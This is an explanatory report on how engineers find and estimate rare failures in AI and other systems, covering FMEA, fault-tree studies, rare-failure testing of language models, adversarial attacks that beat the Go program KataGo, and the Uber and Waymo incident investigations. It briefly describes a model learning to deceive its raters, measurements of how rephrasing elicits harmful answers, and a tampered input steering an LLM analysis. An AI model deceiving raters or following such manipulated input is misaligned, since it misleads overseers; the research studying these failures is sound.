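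Scoring is harder when the failure has little history. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on human ratings that learns to deceive people because the training rewards outputs that trick the raters. The severity is catastrophic, the occurrence is low but above zero, and detection is extremely unlikely. On the usual scales, those ratings might be 10 × 1 × 10, for a risk priority number (RPN) of 100. A moderate failure scored 5 × 5 × 5 would rank higher, at 125.

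*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to carry out safety analyses. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the analysis. Each leads to a definite safety rule, but these hazards concern the software around the model and give little indication of which questions the model will get wrong.

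There is some evidence that such hazards match real incidents, though it comes from conventional service reliability. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But the incidents had already happened, and knowing about an incident may make it easier to see how an analysis would have caught it.

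### Missing branches on a fault tree

None of these methods can rank a hazard that nobody has written down. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a list omits something important. Their fault tree of reasons a car might not start had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

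In the study Slovic and colleagues describe, 93 college students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups were told in the instructions that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. Students who allowed for the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "all other problems".

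They moved only a small part of it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about fifteen years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | "Other" if they had allowed for everything missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
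| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students. Still, the mechanics missed more than half of that share in a field they knew well, and the groups were small: 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one.

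In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also thought cars were less likely overall to fail to start, so an incomplete list can make the whole system look safer. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important. A team that divides a familiar hazard into many rows may therefore unintentionally give it too much weight.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate the "other" branch. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Trusting an expert's diagram is reasonable, and that trust could explain why managers accept an incomplete hazard list. It is a much weaker explanation for why the team that wrote the list left hazards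 out.

A related problem is that FMEA occurrence scores for rare failures are often guesses. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and at a million to one or more, 90%. Experts can do badly too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would fail. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. An occurrence score of 1 therefore deserves some suspicion unless data support it.

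### Two teams, one process

The fault-tree experiments gave people a list that somebody else had shortened. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, looked at what happens when teams write their own. She recruited two teams of seven from two hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust, each with at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. In four 90-minute meetings, each team analysed the same process, the use of two intravenous antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin.

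The teams drew similar flowcharts, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 were on both lists, and the teams gave different risk priority numbers (RPNs) to every one of those. For giving the drug to the wrong patient, one team's RPN was 12 and the other's was 168. Their lists of the five most urgent failures had nothing in common, so a hospital would have spent its money on different problems depending on which team it asked.

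Who was on each team explains some of this. One team had a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. The other had four pharmacists and included pharmacy review twice. But people can disagree even when they score the same list. In *Comparison of failure modes and effects analyses*, medical physicists and trainee doctors scored the failures of two methods of planning radiation treatment. The trainees' average RPN for one method was twice that for the other, while the physicists found no significant difference.

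The small overlap also gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Applied to Shebl's lists, the same formula gives

$$N \approx \frac{50 \times 50}{17} \approx 147$$

possible failures. The teams listed 83 different ones between them, which would leave about 64 on neither list. This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. If some failures are obvious to everybody, the true number is higher. If the teams described the same failure in such different terms that Shebl could not match them, it is lower.

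Shebl and colleagues later compared the two lists with the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents from the three years up to January 2009, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports. Incident reports are an incomplete record, and 22 is a small number, but the teams met in 2009, so they had failed to list something that had already gone wrong repeatedly in their own hospitals.

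Reading the incident reports first would have fixed that gap. The radiotherapy researchers suggest starting from a template of failures that other departments have found, which should help with failures that have happened before. Lack of time can also limit the analysis. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* reports that groups with little time for discussion mainly listed common failures from routine practice. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial of FMEA in children's hospital care, in which staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. They dropped seven for lack of time, and in three cases the person responsible thought the analysis unnecessary.

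### Guessing what an AI will find easy

Designers may also overlook a failure because the task looks too easy to fail. People normally infer one ability from a related one, and this works fairly well for judging other people, since someone who can do university physics can usually add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this habit in judgements about language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* and called it the human generalization function.

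Vafa and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had answered another question, and then asked them for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They then trained a small language model to predict people's revisions and used it to test how well eight AI models matched human expectations.

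The scoring rule was

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the AI's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $b$ is the person's belief that it will be right. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to being doubtful about wrong answers. A person with a given $\alpha$ should rely on the AI only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This is the same threshold as in the cost calculation for catastrophic failures, with $\alpha$ as the cost of one failure divided by the benefit of one success.

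When a wrong answer mattered as much as a right one, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models, scoring 0.569 out of 1. At a threshold of 99%, it did worst, because people who had seen it succeed expected too much of it elsewhere. But the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the reversal is suggestive at most. Even 99% is a low threshold for catastrophic failures. The car maker who weighed one accident against 100 million miles would need 99.999999%.

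Almost anyone might have made some of the mistaken inferences. In one example, the language model Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly, which made people more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another, it kept track of players swapping positions on a football team and then failed on a nearly identical question.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked whether models rarely make errors on questions that people find easy. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They scored difficulty from 0 to 100, based on a survey of how often people expected an average person to fail. The models got more questions wrong as difficulty rose, so human judgement was a useful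 guide. But with a few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on science questions, the models were unreliable even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

Human checking did not make up for this, because people in a second survey often accepted wrong answers as right. Easy questions were reasonably safe only for addition and anagrams. Newer models also declined to answer much less often and gave plausible wrong answers instead. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers had trained these models on harder material and penalised hedging, but did not test this explanation by retraining.

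### What newer models have changed

The models tested in both studies are now outdated. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five models answered 100 questions in two languages, and only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. One question asked for a simple fact, the smallest human chromosome, and half the answers gave chromosome 22 instead of 21. The mistake is understandable because chromosomes are numbered roughly from largest to smallest. Failures on easy questions have become much rarer, at least on exam questions, but they still happen.

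The questions humans find hard are only a loose guide to the ones models get wrong. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* found that question difficulty for students and for models had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.33 on two exams with over 3,200 questions each. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* identified 147 questions on which the most popular human answer was wrong. The models got 80% of these right, compared with 96% of the rest. A designer who tests only the questions humans find hard will probably catch most errors on exams like these, but can't be sure that the models get the easy ones right.

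People still seem to expect AI to resemble themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted GPT-4o's choices in various economic decisions, and their predictions were closer to human choices than to the model's. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also overestimated how much time AI would save on simple tasks, where using it took ten seconds longer. This mistake is about speed, not errors, but it could lead people to hand over simple work without much thought.

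People who see an AI tool fail at easy tasks may not rely on it any less than people who see it fail at hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. The errors were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

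Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which errors on easy tasks did lower people's estimates of accuracy, and in their own survey they found a small effect on how well people expected AI to perform. So people may notice that a mistake was silly without changing how much they rely on the tool. Alternatively, people may have learned the pattern of errors easily. Someone who has seen a tool fail only on simple diagrams can still use it for complex ones.

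Most participants in these experiments were members of the public. Developers see far more of a model's mistakes and may have more accurate expectations, or they may have seen so many successes that they are even more confident than the participants. Applying these results to what designers leave off a hazard list is plausible, but it is an inference.

### Hindsight

After a failure, people tend to think that the designers should have seen it coming. Fischhoff studied this tendency a few years before the fault-tree experiments. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People tended to think that, given the account, the ending they had been told was the likely one. Asking them to answer as if they did not know the ending did not get rid of the effect. In another study, students estimated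 the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to remember their estimates, they tended to recall higher figures than they had given for events that they believed had happened.

Hindsight makes a designer's omission look careless to others, but it cannot explain the omission itself because it begins only after the failure. The evidence for hindsight is strong, but it comes from experiments about history and politics, so the size of the effect there does not show how much hindsight distorts an engineering inquiry. The evidence that people leave hazards off lists comes from real hospital teams and working mechanics, whose tasks are closer to what designers do. The evidence linking human expectations to design decisions is the weakest, because the experiments measured what users believe rather than what developers test.

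An investigator can often tell these explanations apart if the firm kept dated records. Suppose the court's firm had a hazard list from before the launch. If "reopened case" was on it with an RPN of 20, the team foresaw the failure but scored it too low for it to get attention. If it was missing, the test plan may show why. A note that nobody needed to check whether the agent could tell open cases from closed ones, because it obviously could, would suggest that the team misjudged how hard this was.

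To find out whether the failure was foreseeable, the investigator could give the original design documents to several engineers who have not heard about the deleted files and ask them what might go wrong. If most of them mention reopened cases, the firm has little excuse. If hardly any do, the failure was obvious only in hindsight, and a more careful meeting of the same kind would probably not have prevented it.

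## Tests that search for rare failures

Tests can reveal failures that nobody thought to put on a hazard list. But ordinary tests use typical cases, so they will usually miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. Researchers have developed several ways to search for such failures directly. In one search, they found that a Go program far stronger than any human could lose to an opponent that amateurs beat easily.

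### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to stand without falling. The typical robot fell in about one of every 110,000 episodes, each a single run from some starting pose. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

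That clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. The usual upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$, so 10,000 clean episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, 33 times the robot's real rate. The tester would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the robot's entire training, which took fewer than 300,000.

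The tolerable rate of a catastrophic failure is about $b/C$, where $b$ is the benefit of one success and $C$ is the harm from one failure. A tester therefore needs about $3C/b$ trials without a failure. The car maker would need 300 million miles without an at-fault accident, and would arguably have to start again after every software change.

The formula also holds only if the trials resemble later use. Applied to the 400,000 files that the court's agent cleared in its first year, it gives an upper limit of about 1 disastrous deletion per 133,000 files. That limit did not apply to the reopened cases, which were unlike those files.

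### Learning where to look

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues proposed choosing tests instead of drawing them at random. Their results from small simulated systems are now mainly of historical interest, but current research on language models still uses some of the same ideas.

The researchers began with a failure predictor, a small neural network that estimates how likely the robot is to fall from a given pose. Training a predictor takes many examples of failure, and the finished robot rarely fell. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, and the researchers already had those records from training. They trained the predictor on them and included how far along in training each version was as an input. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses, ran the simulator only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the robot fell. The predictor takes much less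 computation than the simulator, so checking the discarded poses added very little to the total.

In a second experiment, a simulated car drove around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The first two rows below are medians over five trained agents.

| Episodes needed | Humanoid | Car |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, testing at random | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| To find one failure, using the predictor | 33 | 5 |
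| To estimate the failure rate, testing at random | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, using the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

For the car, the median speedup in finding a failure was 198-fold. For the humanoid, the expected time to the first fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The estimates in the last two rows had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

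Estimating the rate takes an extra step, because a test that favours dangerous poses will make the robot look worse than it is. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result. If poses in ordinary use follow a distribution $p_X$ and the tester draws them from another distribution $q$, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\, C_t,$$

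where $X_t$ is the pose in test $t$, and $C_t$ is 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose one pose in a thousand is dangerous, and the robot falls from dangerous poses 1% of the time and never from the others. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester who takes half of 1,000 tests from dangerous poses should see about five falls. Dangerous poses are 500 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each fall gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. With five falls, the estimate is $5 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. If the predictor $f$ is exactly right, choosing each pose in proportion to $p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$ gives the most precise estimate.

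The method relies on weak and strong versions of the robot failing in similar ways. Suppose there is also a pose, occurring once in 100,000 episodes, from which the finished robot always falls but the weaker versions don't. This doubles the true failure rate. But the predictor's training data includes no falls from this pose, so the tester treats it as safe, and it has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing in the 1,000 tests. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, because the rare run that includes the pose will produce a huge overestimate. A tester who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get half the true rate, with no sign that anything is wrong. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and they checked their estimates against millions of random episodes, which is possible for a simulated robot but not for a car on real roads.

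Another method was to rerun the poses that had made the robot fall during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but for one humanoid it found none, even though that robot still fell from other poses.

### Forecasting what a language model will rarely do

A language model may answer billions of queries a day, while a safety test typically covers hundreds or thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in deployment from tests in which none had occurred.

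Their method uses near misses. A model picks its words partly at random, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but it is much closer to failing than a query with a probability of 1 in a billion. The researchers measured this probability for every test query and examined how the highest values grew as the number of queries increased.

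Let $p_n$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for large $n$ and under fairly general conditions,

$$-\log p_n = A\,n^{-d},$$

where $A$ and $d$ are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimated them from the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose the level is $10^{-6}$ for one query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula implies that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase. The level is then about $10^{-2.7}$, or 1 in 460, for one query in 10,000, and about 1 in 60 for one in 100,000. A developer could see this coming without having observed a single failure.

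Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests for dangerous information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten with the highest probabilities. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

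The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and they assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries. Real users change what they ask, and some try to make the model fail. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

Measuring very small elicitation probabilities also takes a lot of computation, because the obvious way is to ask the same question thousands of times. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by computing the probability of one particular bad answer, which ignores the other bad answers the model might give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling instead. It samples answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights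 each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered copy's. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary repeated sampling and generally produced matching estimates.

The same study shows that testing one answer per question can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Small changes in wording also had large effects. One paraphrase with essentially the same meaning raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when another user phrases the request differently.

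Angell and colleagues tested fairly small models on single questions and used another AI model to classify which answers were harmful. Some of their estimates of the rate of harmful answers are as low as 5 in a trillion. Drawing 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm an estimate that low, because finding no harmful answers among them only shows that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The method is well supported for probabilities around 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but much less so for far smaller ones.

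### The Go program and the ring

These methods estimate how often a system will fail on a known mix of cases, whereas adversarial search looks for cases that make it fail, whether or not they would ever come up in ordinary use. The most thorough example concerns Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board.

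KataGo is a free Go program from 2019 that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs likely next moves and a probability of winning. The program usually searches possible continuations before choosing a move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that KataGo's best network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it used more than 128 visits per move.

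Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it had no access to the network's weights and had to follow the rules of Go.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while ahead. The researchers then added a conventional rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost every game. This test, which was close to ordinary debugging, showed that passing early had caused KataGo's defeats.

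They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a stranger weakness. The adversary builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves that a person who has played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

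More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The adversary beat the original, unpatched program at every level tested.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move, even on a powerful home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions, each its last chance to win a game it had lost with a million visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

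The adversary that beat KataGo was otherwise a weak player. It ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and an amateur on the research team beat it easily. A Go expert on the team learned its method by studying its games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo run by somebody else. The expert won even after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other top Go programs in the same way.

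KataGo had played about 57 million games against itself in training, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that such programs have trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. If so, the weakness went unnoticed because the situations that exposed it hardly ever arose, as in the 10,000 clean episodes.

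### Looking inside the network

To find out where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the change hardly affected the game. The same player was ahead, the same groups were safe or doomed, and the best moves were the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, which is good evidence that the ring shape itself affects KataGo's judgement.

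The researchers then compared the activations. Each layer of the network has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels also differed when the researchers compared the 2022 network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. Those channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and moving the stone did not affect it.

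The comparison is suggestive, but it uses few positions and shows only a correlation. Other measurements showed the old and new networks starting to diverge well before layer 26, and the researchers say these channels may not be the root cause. To settle the question, someone would need to change the channels, for instance by replacing their activations with those from another run (activation patching), and see whether KataGo's judgement improved.

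### Repairs that did not last

Beginning in December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which an adversary was building a ring. This worked very well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the repaired program, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks, which had trained on many more ring positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, adds a result for the December 2023 network with more search.

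| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 1,600 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The second row alone would have seemed to prove that the repair worked. The later rows show that the weakness remained in the newest network tested, from May 2024. They do not show that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries differed and had different amounts of training.

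Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness in the December 2023 network. KataGo gives away two stones where it would normally take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The "gift" adversary, which exploits this mistake, won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

The researchers then tried a more systematic repair. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a little search, the final KataGo could beat every earlier adversary. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. To a human, the rings from different rounds look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning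 what they had in common.

Their third attempt tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates this program just short of superhuman. An adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, also by capturing rings, so the weakness does not require convolution.

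Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how rings work. They did not test this by training a strong program another way. In their nine-round experiment, KataGo played 18% of its games in each round against an adversary and the weakness remained, which suggests that a shortage of opponents who build rings is not the whole explanation.

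A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Beyond the Board* had blamed convolution, but conceded the point after the transformer result and now suspects that the attacks delay the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Delay probably does help the adversary. In games that Wang and colleagues sampled, the gap between KataGo's last chance to avoid capture and the capture itself averaged 6.4 moves when KataGo searched little and 8.4 when it searched a lot. But delay cannot fully explain the rings, because breaking a ring changed KataGo's evaluation even when the best moves stayed the same.

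### What a trigger reveals about the cause

A successful search gives investigators a trigger they can reuse, so they can change one feature at a time and see which ones matter, as Wang and colleagues did with the stones in the ring. The trigger does not explain why the system fails, and the obvious explanation may be wrong. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) describes a search for sequences of moves that make a board-game model play an illegal move. The researchers used a probe to read the board position from the model's activations and concluded that a misread board, the obvious explanation, did not account for the illegal moves.

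A search also cannot show how common a failure is. Ring captures were so rare in normal play that most KataGo users had no reason to worry about them. Once people knew the trick, anyone who wanted to beat a Go program could set up a ring on purpose. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the risk when someone can gain by causing the failure.

Developers need to search again from the beginning to find out whether a repair has removed the weakness. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives some evidence that this applies beyond Go. The researchers trained six defences for learned agents and tested each against 432 versions of one kind of attack. The versions that worked best against one defence were mostly different from those that worked best against another, so a developer who reused the old attacks could easily conclude that a new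 defence was much stronger than it was.

The effort needed to find the next trigger is a useful measure of progress, because a partial repair can still make the system harder to defeat. Wang and colleagues needed much more computing for each additional win against the repaired KataGo, and they thought that far more training of the same kind might eventually make the program impractical to exploit. Before relying on a retrained agent, the court's firm should search for other files in which an old case number outweighs a clear sign that the case is open, and measure how long it takes to find one.

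## Investigations of accidents in deployed systems

A tester who finds a failure can repeat it with small changes and see which ones matter. An accident investigator usually has to work from one event and its surviving records while the company is already changing the system. If the company repairs what the investigator blamed, the repair tests the diagnosis, but seldom as cleanly as an experiment would.

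### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs, video of the road and the operator, and the operator's phone records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified the woman in the last seconds before the crash and the paths it predicted for her.

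| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
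| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path using its class and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. In this case, the earlier positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road, but the software discarded them whenever it reclassified the object.

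Even a correct classification might not have been enough. By default, the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. It could do so only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian while it measured her speed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* from the same investigation states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

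The software predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it did not brake then. Uber's engineers had added a one-second pause before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Afterward, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph.

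The pause probably mattered less than the discarded positions. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Braking at once, as hard as the software's other settings allowed, would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 30 to 35 mph, because one setting limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. A correct prediction two seconds earlier would have let the car stop in time.

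Most of these faults were in rules that engineers had written, so the NTSB could describe them as exactly as software bugs. The classifier is the part most likely to have been learned, and its mistakes remain largely unexplained. The technical report attributes even the misclassification to the lack of a crosswalk. The final report treats the misclassification as a separate limitation and gives only a general reason, that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

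The NTSB also asked why nothing else had prevented the crash. The operator was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but Uber disabled it during self-driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no dedicated safety manager.

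Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. The test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the software's predictions did not account for jaywalking. STPA, which traces the information each controller has and the actions it takes, is meant to catch such mismatches between operators and software.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber test car's crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the decision of the pedestrian, who had taken drugs, to cross where she did. All of these may well have made a difference. Singling out the operator reflects whose job it was to watch, but it is less useful to someone designing the next test car. According to the same report, people are very poor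 at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails, so a design that relies on them to do it has a predictable weakness.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for jaywalkers. It also removed the pause and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and braked in time. This shows that the new version could handle this event, although Uber ran the simulation itself. Because the new version included all of these changes and others, the simulation cannot show which change would have saved the pedestrian.

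Thatcham Research, a British organisation, isolated the effect of the Volvo's own emergency braking much better. It drove the same model, with that system switched on, towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. This is good evidence that disabling the system made the crash worse, although doing so played no part in the software's mistakes about the woman.

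### Waymo and the school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis because the cars could drive past stopped school buses. The company explained the cause in its filing with NHTSA. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, when a release in August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, a robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive off. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all the cars so that they no longer put clearing the bus's path ahead of staying stopped.

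The early dates fit this explanation. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first violation it attributes to this cause happened on September 22. The weakness in the features already existed, but it had no effect until the new predictions triggered it. If this was the only cause, the violations should have ended with the fix.

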